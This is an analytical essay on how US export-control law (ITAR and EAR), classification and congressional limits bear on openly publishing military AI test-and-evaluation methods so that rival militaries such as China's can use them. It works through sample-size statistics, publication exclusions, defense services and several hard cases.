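# Open publication as a way to share military AI safety methods with rival states despite export controls

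## Military AI assurance and the laws that stop states handing it to rivals

Open publication could let a state make a rival's military AI safer without dealing with the rival directly. A government that fears accidents with AI-enabled weapons has reason to want all militaries, including those it may one day fight, to test their systems properly. Its export laws forbid most direct help to those rivals but mostly don't restrict published information, so it could fund research that anyone may read, release testing software to the public, or support academic meetings that scientists from the rival state attend. Most discussion of this approach is American, with China and Russia as the rivals, so the laws that matter here are American too.

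### What assurance consists of

Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify trusting a system to behave as intended in the conditions where it will be used. The part militaries know best is test and evaluation, which covers the trials, measurements and analysis they use to decide whether a system is fit to field. A system can pass every trial and still lack assurance, for instance if it was tested in a desert but will be used in a forest.

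Suppose a surveillance drone sends its camera images to a neural network that sorts vehicles into types, and any vehicle the network labels a missile launcher goes to a human analyst as a proposed target. The drone sees 100,000 vehicles in a day, and ten of them are launchers. If the network finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary vehicle in every thousand, the analyst receives about 109 proposals, of which nine are right. About eleven proposals in twelve are therefore wrong, even though a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent looks excellent on a specification sheet.

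Catching this depends partly on knowing what process to follow. Someone has to set the requirement in terms of what the analyst will see, keep the testers independent of the builders, order new tests whenever the builders retrain the network, and have the authority to refuse to field it. Someone also has to train the analysts, because people who work with a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it.

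The amount of testing needed depends on the false-alarm rate being claimed. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent test images of ordinary vehicles produce no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be 0.05 or less, which requires n to be roughly 3/p. A claim of "below one in a thousand" therefore takes about 3,000 images without a false alarm, and a claim of "below one in a hundred thousand" takes about 300,000. The calculation is textbook statistics, but it assumes that the images are independent and resemble what the drone will meet, which is hard to ensure. Three thousand frames of the same convoy are worth little more than one frame, and images taken in July are weak evidence of how the system will perform in January.

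Software does the repetitive work. A test harness runs the network on the images, adds fog, glare or partial cover to find which conditions sharply lower its scores, and records the results so that testers can compare versions. Other software runs in the field and warns the operator when an image looks unlike anything in the training set.

Data is the fourth ingredient and by far the most sensitive. The testers need labelled images from the real camera, showing the vehicles that the military expects to meet. A rival who obtained these images would learn how sharp the camera is and which vehicles interest its owner. If the rival also had the test results, it would learn which disguises work. A state could therefore share some of the four ingredients much more freely than others. The statistical methods are already published, while almost no military would give away the images.

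### Why a state might want its rival to test well

States have reason to care how their rivals test military AI because accidents can have effects across borders, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions differ from their training data, and militaries have little data on rare events such as a nuclear attack. Competition makes this worse because a military that suspects its opponent of rushing a system into service has a reason to shorten its own trials. If the opponent reasons the same way, both end up fielding systems they have not tested enough.

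Those systems then meet in places like the South China Sea. A human crew ordered to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can work out what its commanders would want in an unexpected situation, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming, and nobody can call it back if it has lost its communications link. If it fires, the government on the receiving end has to decide whether a leader ordered the shot, the machine did what its programmers intended in a situation they had not foreseen, or it malfunctioned. Some of what Horowitz and Scharre wrote about the limits of AI is out of date, because models have become much better at handling context since 2021. The ambiguity remains because an outside observer can know little about the software and orders behind a shot.

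In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) proposed that states exchange results from evaluations and from red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They point out that a state's claim of malfunction is easier to believe if it had already disclosed the flaw that caused the incident. A military that never looked for the flaw has no earlier disclosure to support its claim.

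How well rival militaries test their systems is harder to establish. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise on AI and defense, judged in its 2021 final report that Russia and China were likely to field systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. In its summary of the same chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI more cautiously claimed that there is "little evidence" of equally rigorous procedures among US competitors. One would expect little evidence from secretive militaries whether they test well or not. The worry about escalation requires only that the rival's testing is imperfect and that an accident could hurt both sides.

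A serious objection to sharing safety methods is that they can also make a rival's weapons more effective. A classifier that stops mistaking trucks for launchers, for example, causes fewer tragedies but also wastes fewer missiles. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this problem and conclude that a state would have to weigh whether an adversary with unreliable AI or one with effective AI is the greater danger to it. They do not claim to know the answer in general.

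RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the second part of the objection from nuclear history. American policymakers declined to share nuclear safety locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall risk. The same can happen with AI. If better testing halves the accident rate per deployment, but the rival responds by deploying three times as many systems, accidents rise by half. Nobody seems to have good data on whether a military would respond this way with AI weapons.

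The shared interest is therefore strongest where an accident would be catastrophic for both sides and the safety method adds little to combat performance. Preventing an unauthorized launch meets these conditions far better than improving a targeting aid does. The target classifier is a useful example partly because it is a hard case.

### Sending a test plan to China's military

Suppose the Pentagon decides to share the classifier's test plan with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and asks the contractor that wrote the plan to send a copy. The plan sets out the requirement, the number of images, the conditions to simulate and the pass/fail rules.

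Classification stops the first attempt, because a test plan for a real weapon system normally includes the camera's range, the conditions in which the classifier must work, and the weak points that the testers mean to probe. Much of this is likely to be classified, and US officials may give classified information to a foreign government only after a formal decision to disclose it. They are very unlikely to approve disclosure to the PLA. The contractor can avoid this barrier by writing a version that keeps the procedure and statistical methods but omits every number from the real system.

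The clean version is then subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting arms and related technical data and services. The US Munitions List sets out what these rules control. According to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the current online edition of the regulations, the list covers services and technical data as well as weapons. Technical data includes information needed to test a defense article, so a document can fall under the ITAR even if it has never been classified.

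An exporter could apply for a licence to share the material with most countries, but an application for China has almost no chance. Section 126.1 of the ITAR, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, lists countries to which the United States has a policy of denying licences for defense articles and services, including China, Iran and North Korea. Most of the exemptions that exporters can use elsewhere do not apply to these countries. Without written approval, nobody may even propose an export to one of them, to its embassy, or to a person acting for it. A proposal is information detailed enough to let the buyer decide whether to acquire the item. Anyone who knows of such a proposal must report it to the State Department immediately. A contractor who emailed a Chinese attaché a full outline of the plan and offered to send the rest would probably already be in breach.

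The State Department added Russia to the policy of denial in March 2021, after the Secretary of State determined that its government had used chemical weapons, and announced the change in the Federal Register (2021). Officials may still approve exports to Russia for government space cooperation, case by case. The form of the rule would allow a similar exception for AI safety. The executive branch has less freedom with China, because the ban on arms exports rests partly on the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China* (2016).

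The contractor's lawyers may conclude that the clean plan is no longer about a weapon, because it is general enough to serve for any camera and any set of objects. The plan would then fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. These start from the opposite presumption, that a person needs no licence unless a specific rule requires one, as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *General Prohibitions*.

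One rule that does require a licence depends on who will use the item and for what purpose, and it mainly targets militaries. Its scope varies by country. For Russia and Belarus it covers everything subject to the EAR except basic food and medicine; the Commerce Department extended it to Belarus on those terms in *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022). For China it covers a list of specified goods, software and technology. A general method for testing image classifiers might not be on that list, but a cautious exporter would still hesitate to export it without a licence, because Commerce also restricts exports to many Chinese organizations by name and whether the ITAR applies instead is a matter of judgement.

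The Pentagon could also have an officer hand over the plan at a meeting instead of going through a contractor, but Congress has restricted such contacts with both China and Russia. Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 forbids the Secretary of Defense to approve contacts with the PLA that would create a security risk by exposing it to certain subjects, including reconnaissance, advanced combat operations and transfers of military technology. A test plan for a targeting aid touches on several of these. The section exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work, and it has no end date. Section 1232 of the act for fiscal year 2017 barred the Pentagon from spending money on bilateral military cooperation with Russia until Moscow changed its conduct in Ukraine, though the Secretary could waive the bar. It applies only to a given year's funds, so Congress has to renew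 it to keep it in force, and did so repeatedly in the following years.

A determined president could overcome most of these legal barriers, because officials can write exceptions, sign waivers and declassify documents. But an official would have to approve each step, and a political opponent could fairly describe any of them as helping the Chinese army aim its weapons. Published information mostly falls outside both sets of export rules, so publication looks attractive to anyone who wants to share safety methods with rivals without those political fights.

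### Where the idea comes from

The idea of helping an enemy to be careful is older than military AI. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. Writers on AI often cite one case from that period, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. US officials first discussed PALs in public in 1962.

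Horowitz and Scharre include sharing AI safety research in a list of confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification and transparency that make accidental war less likely. Four items on the list concern testing and safety. States could publicly stress the importance of testing, reveal how their own test processes work, agree on international test standards, or share civilian research on AI safety. Horowitz and Scharre offer the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz flight, in which American and Soviet crews docked in orbit, as a model for sharing research. They note that shared knowledge could be used to improve weapons, and suggest limiting this risk by choosing research topics carefully. They present the measures for discussion and say they are not advocating any particular one.

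NSCAI recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, and added that, if appropriate, the methods "could be shared with Russia and China". In an endnote, the commission compared these features with PALs but was not sure that AI has an equivalent technology, one that reduces the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without also making the weapon much better. The commission's published summary of the chapter keeps the recommendation to fund the research but omits the clause about sharing it, so sharing was hardly central to its programme. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI".

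Later writers have been more wary. RAND accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese AI but argues that cooperation should avoid technical matters because many safety techniques also improve performance. It prefers topics such as incident reporting and risk management, where China has experience that the United States lacks. RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers would discover the same techniques anyway, a lead of just a few months could matter.

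None of these proposals involves publishing with the rival among the intended readers. Horowitz and Scharre envisage joint civilian research, and NSCAI has one government passing a method to another, which is the kind of transfer that the ITAR blocks. Open publication has the same purpose as these proposals but relies on the same legal basis as ordinary science.

A government can share safety methods openly by funding papers or releasing tools. It can fund papers through grants for testing research, on the usual academic condition that the results are published. Papers convey mathematics well and describe processes reasonably well. A tool, such as a test harness that any laboratory can download and run, provides working software and includes many small decisions that papers leave out. Both can omit the images that make a test realistic, and anyone applying the method to a real weapon must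 then supply their own.

Joint workshops let participants ask questions. A Chinese engineer who has read the paper on sample sizes can ask what to do when the images are not independent, and the answer may be more useful than the paper. Such workshops have a long record in the nuclear field. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects including security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Such meetings can also continue when official contact breaks down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organization, held a dialogue on nuclear security with Chinese partners outside Beijing in July 2026, when strategic competition had derailed official engagement (NTI, 2026). This was a Track 2 dialogue, in which academics and former officials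 from rival states talk without speaking for their governments. NSCAI recorded that Chinese experts had also joined several Track 2 dialogues on the safety of military AI in the year before its report.

Neither NSCAI nor RAND identifies a government that has openly said it publishes assurance research to make a rival's weapons safer, and no such statement is widely known. The closest example in RAND's account is the aim of the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to have good safety practice "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible". The institute was a civilian body, and its statement concerned AI in general and did not mention militaries. Governments already pay for the grants, free software and workshops, but for other reasons. Using them deliberately to improve a rival's military AI remains a proposal.

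## What export-control law counts as published

The two sets of American export rules define published information differently. Under the Commerce Department's EAR, an author can usually free information from the controls by releasing it. Under the State Department's ITAR, releasing details of a weapon generally requires an official's approval first. A government that hopes a rival's engineers will read its work on testing therefore has to know which rules cover the material before publishing it.

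### What the Commerce Department's rules leave out

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR lists information and software that the regulations do not cover. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, includes six entries in this list. Most assurance work would fall under two of them, published information and the results of fundamental research. The other four cover university teaching, patents and standards work, general descriptions of systems, and telemetry. Being outside the regulations is better than being exempt from one licence requirement, because the restrictions on military end users and on named Chinese organizations don't apply either.

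Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. The section's examples include open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and websites open to everyone, but other open channels also count. Nobody in government has to approve the release. A PDF on a personal website counts, but one on a portal that admits only US citizens does not.

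A manuscript can count as published before it appears in print if its author sends it to a co-author, a journal's editors or reviewers, the organizers of an open conference, or people doing fundamental research, and intends it to become public once accepted. Datasets, images and algorithms qualify on the same terms. An American statistician, for example, could send a draft on sample sizes to a journal's reviewer in Beijing without a Commerce Department licence.

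Section 734.8 protects work before it is published. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Whatever arises during such research is outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore sit in on an American laboratory's weekly meetings about classifier testing. The protection does not cover what the laboratory receives to do the work. If the Air Force lends the laboratory controlled sensor software, the student may need a licence to see it.

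A sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas, or for its own trade secrets, without the research losing this status. A federal laboratory may also run its usual review of papers by its staff. The research does not have to be done at a university, so a company's team can qualify if the company lets it publish.

The definition of "published" has two exceptions. Certain encryption software stays under the EAR after publication unless its source code meets extra conditions. Files that are ready for a machine to turn into a gun also stay under the EAR. There is no exception for AI software or for model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine how it behaves. The eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text of the section, showed no amendment since April 2024 as of 13 August 2026.

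The Commerce Department came closest to regulating weights in January 2025, when it issued controls on the weights of the most powerful AI models. The controls did not cover models with published weights, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), an analysis in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche systems whose developers keep the weights private. The EAR treats a laboratory that posts the weights of a general image classifier on an open website the same as one that posts a paper.

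### What the State Department's rules leave out

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Revisions to Definition of Export and Related Definitions* (2016) explains that the ITAR controls information only if it relates directly to a defense article or is named on the Munitions List, and only if no exclusion applies. The formula for how many clean test images are needed to support a given false-alarm rate was never controlled. A document that applies the formula to a particular missile seeker probably is controlled, and its author would need an exclusion to publish it.

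The main exclusion is for the "public domain". Section 120.34 of the ITAR (*Public domain*, Code of Federal Regulations) lists eight channels through which published information becomes public domain. The list is dated, since it includes newsstands and second-class mail but not websites, and it counts open conferences only if they take place in the United States. An online archive might count as a library, but the only channel that plainly covers the internet is public release "in any form", which requires approval from the US government agency responsible for the subject.

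The eighth channel is fundamental research in science and engineering, basic or applied, at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. Research at companies, think tanks, government laboratories and foreign universities does not qualify. If a defense ministry gives a British university a grant to work on a weapon's software, it can rely on the EAR's research clause if the subject falls under the EAR, but it will need approval to release the results if the subject falls under the ITAR.

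### How the Pentagon clears a document

Government approval makes the idea workable because a government can approve its own material for release. Suppose an Air Force test center has written a version of the classifier test plan for release. The authors first check each passage against the classification guides for the drone and its camera, which list the facts that are secret. Their organization then looks for unclassified details that could still reveal something sensitive, such as an odd choice of weather conditions that hints at a weakness.

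Until the plan is cleared, it carries a distribution statement, a label that limits who may have it, perhaps to federal agencies and their contractors. To lift the limit, the center submits the plan for security and policy review. The military services clear much routine material themselves, while more sensitive documents go to a central Pentagon office, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. Its staff consult offices that know the subject, then clear the document, clear it with changes, or refuse. A cleared document gets Distribution Statement A, which approves it for unlimited public release. The center still has to put it where the public can find it, because section 120.34 requires information to be generally accessible.

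Other officials can approve releases too. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposal to rewrite many of the ITAR's definitions, listed four sources of valid approval: the department's own export-control office, the Pentagon's security review office, the agency that awarded the contract, if it has the authority, and any other US official with the power to release the material. A contractor who wants to publish a method developed on a weapons programme would therefore normally start with the contracting officer.

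### Whether the reason for publishing matters

The legal argument for open publication is that the exclusions for published information depend on how someone has made the information available, not on the sponsor's motive. If so, a government may lawfully publish a testing method in the hope that the PLA will read it.

The claim about availability is close to right for the EAR. The form of publication can still matter, since BIS's text excludes a printed book of encryption source code but not the same code on a disk. The claim needs amending for the ITAR, whose test for weapons information often includes who approved the release or where the research took place. Both sets of rules exclude only published information and software. The EAR separately controls some activities of Americans that relate to nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain foreign military-intelligence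 users, and the ITAR controls helping a foreign military with its weapons as a "defense service". Publishing a manual therefore doesn't authorize its author to explain it to a foreign military.

The claim about motive holds up better. The EAR's clauses require an intention to publish, and an author who hopes for readers in the PLA meets that requirement as well as one who hopes for tenure. Section 120.34 doesn't mention purpose. Motive could still be evidence that the openness was a pretence. If an agency posted a file on an unlisted page for an hour and emailed the link to one institute in Beijing, it would struggle to argue that the public had access.

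Motive also matters again when an official decides whether to clear a document for release. A security reviewer's job is largely to ask what an adversary could gain, so a reviewer may refuse a document because it would help Chinese engineers test their weapons better. Someone senior would have to tell reviewers that, for a particular class of methods, this is the intended result. The instruction need not be public, but it would be in writing, and Congress could ask to see it.

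So the conclusion is right about export licences but too broad for the law in general. Classification rules still apply, as do any limits in the funding contract. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide for its researchers, warns that sanctions and restrictions on particular organizations can affect what people do even with public material. Posting a paper for everyone is legally simpler than mailing the same paper to a sanctioned institute.

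### What happens when nobody approved the release

Section 120.34 of the ITAR lists ways that information can enter the public domain, and some of them do not mention approval. If an engineer published a controlled missile-test procedure without permission in a journal that public libraries hold, the procedure would appear, from the section's wording alone, to have entered the public domain through the libraries.

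The State Department disagrees, and its 2015 proposal tried to write its view into the ITAR. Under the proposal, technical data released without authorization would stay under the ITAR, whether or not the government had paid for it. Posting such data online would itself be an export, even if the person posting it had no foreign reader in mind. People who passed the data on would break the rules only if they knew that nobody had authorized the original release, though officials could give them that knowledge by sending a notice. The department insisted that the requirement to get approval before release already existed and that the proposal only made it more explicit. In 2013 it had already acted on this view by telling Defense Distributed, a Texas group that designed printable guns, to take its files offline until officials had decided whether the ITAR covered them.

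The proposal stalled in June 2016, when the State Department adopted new definitions of "export" and "release" but left the remaining definitions to later rulemakings. It also dropped the internet clause for the time being and said existing controls would stay in place. JD Supra, a legal news service, listed "public domain" among the terms held back. In September 2016 the State Department (2016) issued another rule that again put off the rest. The public-domain definition was still not a priority in 2025. Stagg (2025), in *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes*, describes ten planned rulemakings, none of which covers it. A 2026 State Department notice, whose title appears in PolicyRisk's *State Dept's Endless Quest for Security Paperwork Feedback*, announces a review of the Munitions List "and Related Definitions and License Exemptions". That might reopen the question,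 but the title alone doesn't show whether "public domain" is one of the definitions.

The 2015 wording is therefore not law, and the regulations never included the specific offence of knowingly passing on unauthorized data. But the department reads the existing text the same way, and anyone who publishes weapons data without approval can't count on a court to disagree. Defense Distributed sued on free-speech grounds, but the case settled in 2018 without a final ruling on whether the government may require permission to publish.

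A government can avoid the dispute over its own documents by approving their release. The risk falls on a professor or company that publishes because officials encourage it but doesn't get clearance. For example, an assistant secretary's speech urging everyone to share safety methods is not approval to publish a particular file.

The proposal's failure also left the publication route narrower than it would have been. The draft would have listed public websites and counted open conferences abroad. It would also have extended the research clause to any fundamental research funded wholly or partly by the US government, wherever it took place. Researchers at a British university or an American non-profit laboratory could then have published Pentagon-funded work on weapons assurance without a separate release decision.

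### What government money does to the research clauses

The terms of a grant can take a project out of the research clauses. Under the ITAR, university work stops being fundamental research if the US government pays for it and attaches specific controls on who may see the results, or if the researchers accept other restrictions on publication. The EAR has a similar rule and gives examples of specific controls, including a government right to withhold permission to publish and a ban on foreign nationals taking part. A general reminder of export laws in the contract does not count as a specific control.

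A cautious programme manager could easily remove this protection by accident, by adding a right to approve papers, even if they expect to approve every one. From the day the university signs, the results may be controlled, and foreign students may have to leave the project. The EAR restores the protection once the government has lifted its restrictions and the researchers are free to publish. The current ITAR clause has no such provision, so a paper on a weapon would need approval for release. A government that wanted to spread assurance methods would have to stop its grant officers from adding their usual review clauses.

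Defense Department funding can also bring the subject of research under the ITAR. Several categories of the Munitions List, including those for aircraft and military electronics, cover developmental items because the department funded them, so an experimental monitoring unit that nobody would otherwise call a weapon may be a defense article. The entries generally exclude items already in production, items that the State Department has assigned to the EAR, and items that the contract describes as being for both civil and military use. If an item really has a civil use, stating it in the contract can therefore keep the item out of these entries years before anyone writes a paper. Even without that statement, information about the item can still enter the public domain through university research or official approval, though the process is longer.

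### Three hard cases

A run-time monitor is software that watches a running system and raises an alarm, or hands over control, when conditions fall outside the range that testers have checked. Suppose an American university develops one with Air Force money, tries it on public driving footage, and submits a paper. If the grant leaves the researchers free to publish, the paper is fundamental research under both sets of rules, and a Chinese student on the team can co-author it.

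The answer would change if the sponsor could hold back papers, because the research clauses would no longer apply. The EAR expressly allows a sponsor to delay a paper briefly to file a patent, but the ITAR clause has no patent exception and excludes research with "other restrictions on publication." If the team also tuned the monitor on recordings from a real targeting pod, the research clause would not cover the recordings, because they are an input to the research. A section reporting how the pod performs in haze would need clearance. The sensible course is to write two papers, one with driving footage and one with the pod recordings, since the first would give a rival nearly all of the method.

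Once a Pentagon handbook on testing AI-enabled systems has been approved for unlimited distribution and put on an open website, it is in the public domain under the ITAR and published under the EAR. It therefore raises the fewest legal doubts of the three. PLA officers may download it, translate it and give it to their own testers.

The approval covers only the text that the reviewers saw. Earlier drafts, the next edition, an annex with worked examples from a real programme, and the slides that the authors use in training all need their own clearance. If a Chinese reader emailed to ask how the authors would set the pass mark for a ship-mounted gun, the handbook's status would not cover the reply, which would contain new information and might amount to a defense service. A handbook meant to work without follow-up questions has to be much more complete than one written for colleagues who can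 easily ask them.

**A public code repository with a module from a missile program.** A contractor releases its test harness as open-source software without asking for approval. Most of it is ordinary code for running a classifier on images and storing the scores. One module calculates confidence intervals. Another, which engineers copied from a missile project, simulates the missile seeker's view when its window heats up in flight.

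The confidence-interval module is mathematics, and it doesn't matter that missile engineers wrote it. The seeker module very probably relates directly to a defense article. The State Department confirmed in 2016 that software controlled under the ITAR counts as technical data, so on its reading, posting the module was an unauthorized export. The contractor can still ask the department for a formal ruling on whether the ITAR covers the module, but it should have asked before release. It can also replace the module with one that uses a generic distortion model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If a German university had copied the whole repository in good faith, the unadopted 2015 rule would have protected it until someone told it about the module. The current text has no such express protection.

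Sharing a repository with the seeker module doesn't make the other files controlled. A harness that encrypts its test logs may raise a separate EAR question, though, because publication alone does not release some encryption software from the regulations. Reviewing a repository file by file before release would avoid these problems. The work is tedious, but it is probably the most useful thing a government could fund if it wanted more such tools published.

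### The rules in Europe

Other Western states' rules are mostly similar to the EAR. They build on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in a 2026 review of how these controls apply to AI that they generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain" and technology that constitutes "basic scientific research". The EU and British control lists take both terms from Wassenaar. In these lists, as in the EAR, public domain means available without restrictions on further dissemination. They require no approval step like the ITAR's.

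Wassenaar's research exemption is narrower than the American ones. It covers basic research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles without a specific practical aim, while the ITAR's research clause expressly includes applied research. A study of how often a ship classifier fails in fog has an obvious practical aim. If a Dutch laboratory did that study and the subject were on a control list, the laboratory would have to rely on the public-domain exemption, which covers the finished paper. It could not assume that drafts and conversations with a Chinese partner were also exempt, as an American laboratory often could under the EAR.

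Much assurance work would not need an exemption. SIPRI explains that controls on technology apply only to what is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and that basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail this test because they have many uses. Labelled training data and trained models are more likely to meet it, since choices about what to label bring them closer to a particular weapon. So a European state could share a testing algorithm more easily than labelled test images.

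SIPRI also describes catch-all controls, which cover unlisted software and technology bound for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The UN has no arms embargo on China or Russia, but states can set stricter controls themselves, and Britain has applied its military end-use control to China since 2022. SIPRI doesn't say whether catch-all controls still apply when a method already in the public domain is headed for a rival's missile programme. States also differ in how strictly they interpret the terms on their control lists, so a European defense ministry couldn't simply rely on the American answer.

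## When workshops and technical help stop being publication

A rival's engineers will have questions about a published test plan, and American law treats answering them very differently from publishing the plan. An answer helps a particular person with a particular problem, rather than making information available to everyone. If the problem concerns a weapon, the answer may need the State Department's approval even if all the information in it is already public.

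### Defense services and technical data

The ITAR call this kind of help a defense service. The eCFR's *Defense service* gives the June 2026 text of section 120.32, which defines the term in three parts. The first is assistance to foreign persons, including training, in a long list of activities involving defense articles, including design, repair, "testing" and "use". The second is giving foreign persons any technical data that the ITAR control. The third is military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction and "military advice".

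Technical data is information, such as the pass/fail limits for a missile seeker. A defense service is usually help, such as working with the seeker's testers to find out why it keeps failing. The two overlap because the second part of the definition also counts handing over the limits as a service. The difference matters most when no technical data is involved. Suppose an American statistician who has never seen a military document helps the PLA decide how many foggy images it needs to test a targeting classifier. She gives it only textbook statistics, but she has assisted a foreign military in testing a defense article.

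The ITAR can apply even when the weapon isn't American. In its 2015 proposal, the State Department noted that the ITAR's definitions have no "U.S.-origin" qualifier, and it claimed jurisdiction over Americans who work on foreign weapons. It did not claim jurisdiction over a foreigner abroad who uses foreign data to help another foreigner with a foreign weapon. A Swiss statistician who gave the PLA the same advice in Geneva would need to consider Swiss law instead.

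### Help that uses only public information

Two provisions of the ITAR settle most of this question. Section 125.1, in the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, exempts public-domain information from the controls. Section 124.1, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, requires approval for defense services even when they involve no technical data, for example when all the information used is in the public domain. So an American needs approval to help PLA testers apply even a public handbook to their drone, and the policy of denial makes that approval almost impossible to get.

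The third part of the definition is harder to reconcile with publication because it says that military training can take place through "information publications and media of all kinds". Read literally, it might cover a handbook that the PLA uses to train its testers, though that reading would make the public-domain exclusion nearly useless for anything a soldier might study, and a handbook posted for everyone doesn't train any particular unit. A Chinese edition with exercises written for a PLA academy would look much more like training. When the State Department proposed a new definition in the Federal Register in 2024, it said it already counts giving foreigners the means to run their own course as training, along with direct teaching. A government that hopes for PLA readers would be safer writing the handbook for its own testers and leaving the translation to others.

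A 2013 State Department draft defined several kinds of assistance as defense services only if they used information from outside the public domain. The 2015 proposal dropped that test. Assistance with testing or repair would instead have been a defense service only if the person helping already knew US technical data directly related to the weapon. Anyone who had helped develop a weapon in the same paragraph of the Munitions List would automatically have met this condition. Under this proposal, a statistician with no weapons background could have helped Brazil's air force test a classifier it had already fielded without approval, while a former missile engineer might have needed approval to give the same advice.

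The change would have done little for China. The 2015 proposal kept a separate clause for governments covered by the ITAR's policy of denial. That clause made help with developing, operating or maintaining a weapon a defense service, whatever the helper knew. The proposal also treated testing done during a weapon's development as part of development, which stayed controlled for every country. One commenter asked the department to remove testing from the definition, and it refused. None of the 2015 changes appear in the June 2026 text.

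The 2024 proposal would instead have covered advice or training that improves a foreign force's military capabilities, even if no weapon was involved. Explaining to the PLA how to keep its testers independent of its builders could then have needed approval. The proposal exempted training made up entirely of scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". A lecture on the number of clean images needed to support a false-alarm rate would probably have been exempt. Advice on who should have the authority to stop a weapon from being fielded probably wouldn't, because it concerns how to run a military. The department received seven comments, and the definition had not changed by June 2026.

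Another part of the ITAR does separate safety from performance, but only for allies. Section 124.2 lets Americans maintain certain US-made equipment for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden without a separate agreement, provided the work does not improve the equipment's performance. It allows improvements "only in the reliability or maintainability" of the equipment, such as a longer average time between failures. The exemption excludes software source code and engineering analysis, so it would do little for a neural network even among allies. It does show that regulators are willing to write a rule that distinguishes making a weapon more reliable from making it more capable. An exception for AI safety would need a similar line, which is harder to draw for a classifier than for an engine because improving a classifier often consists entirely of reducing its errors.

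### What makes a meeting open

Presenting a paper at an open conference can publish it, but the ITAR and the EAR differ on where the conference can be held. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the ITAR clause, which applies only to meetings "in the United States". The EAR clause, which LegalFix gives in its 2019 wording, has no such limit. Presenting a paper at a meeting in Singapore can therefore publish it if it falls under the EAR, but cannot by itself put weapons data into the public domain.

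East Tennessee State University's export guide, *Licenses and Exclusions*, treats a meeting as open if all technically qualified members of the public are eligible to attend and may take notes or make some other personal record. An ordinary academic conference meets this test. A registration fee or a full room probably doesn't change that, as long as the organizers don't use them to choose who hears the talk. A meeting limited to invited guests fails the test, and so does one that bans notes, even if anyone may attend.

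Most track 2 dialogues count as closed under this test, because organizers choose who attends so that participants will speak more freely. Participants can still discuss information that was already public, and much of what people say about testing was never subject to controls. But saying something new at a closed meeting doesn't publish it, so an American who reveals an unpublished detail of a weapon to Chinese professors there has exported it.

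The ITAR's geographical limit also makes it harder to reach the people a state would most want to reach. An engineer from a Chinese military university who wants to attend an open conference in Boston needs an American visa, and officials may refuse it because of where she works. Moving the conference to Singapore avoids that problem, but American speakers must then get any material on weapons approved first. Approval for public release is therefore more useful than a conference invitation, because approved material can be shared in either city.

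### American support for foreign military users

The EAR also restrict what Americans do for certain foreign users. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, current to August 2026, requires US persons, including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before they "support" certain activities. These include work on nuclear explosive devices in most countries outside the American alliance system, on missiles in listed countries, and on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The rule also covers support for military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any service that a person knows may assist one of these users.

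The EAR's definition of military intelligence covers the armed forces' reconnaissance organizations as well as spying. The surveillance drone whose classifier looks for missile launchers could easily belong to a reconnaissance unit. An American who advised that unit on testing would then face this rule even if the ITAR somehow didn't apply, and Commerce would review the licence application with a presumption of denial.

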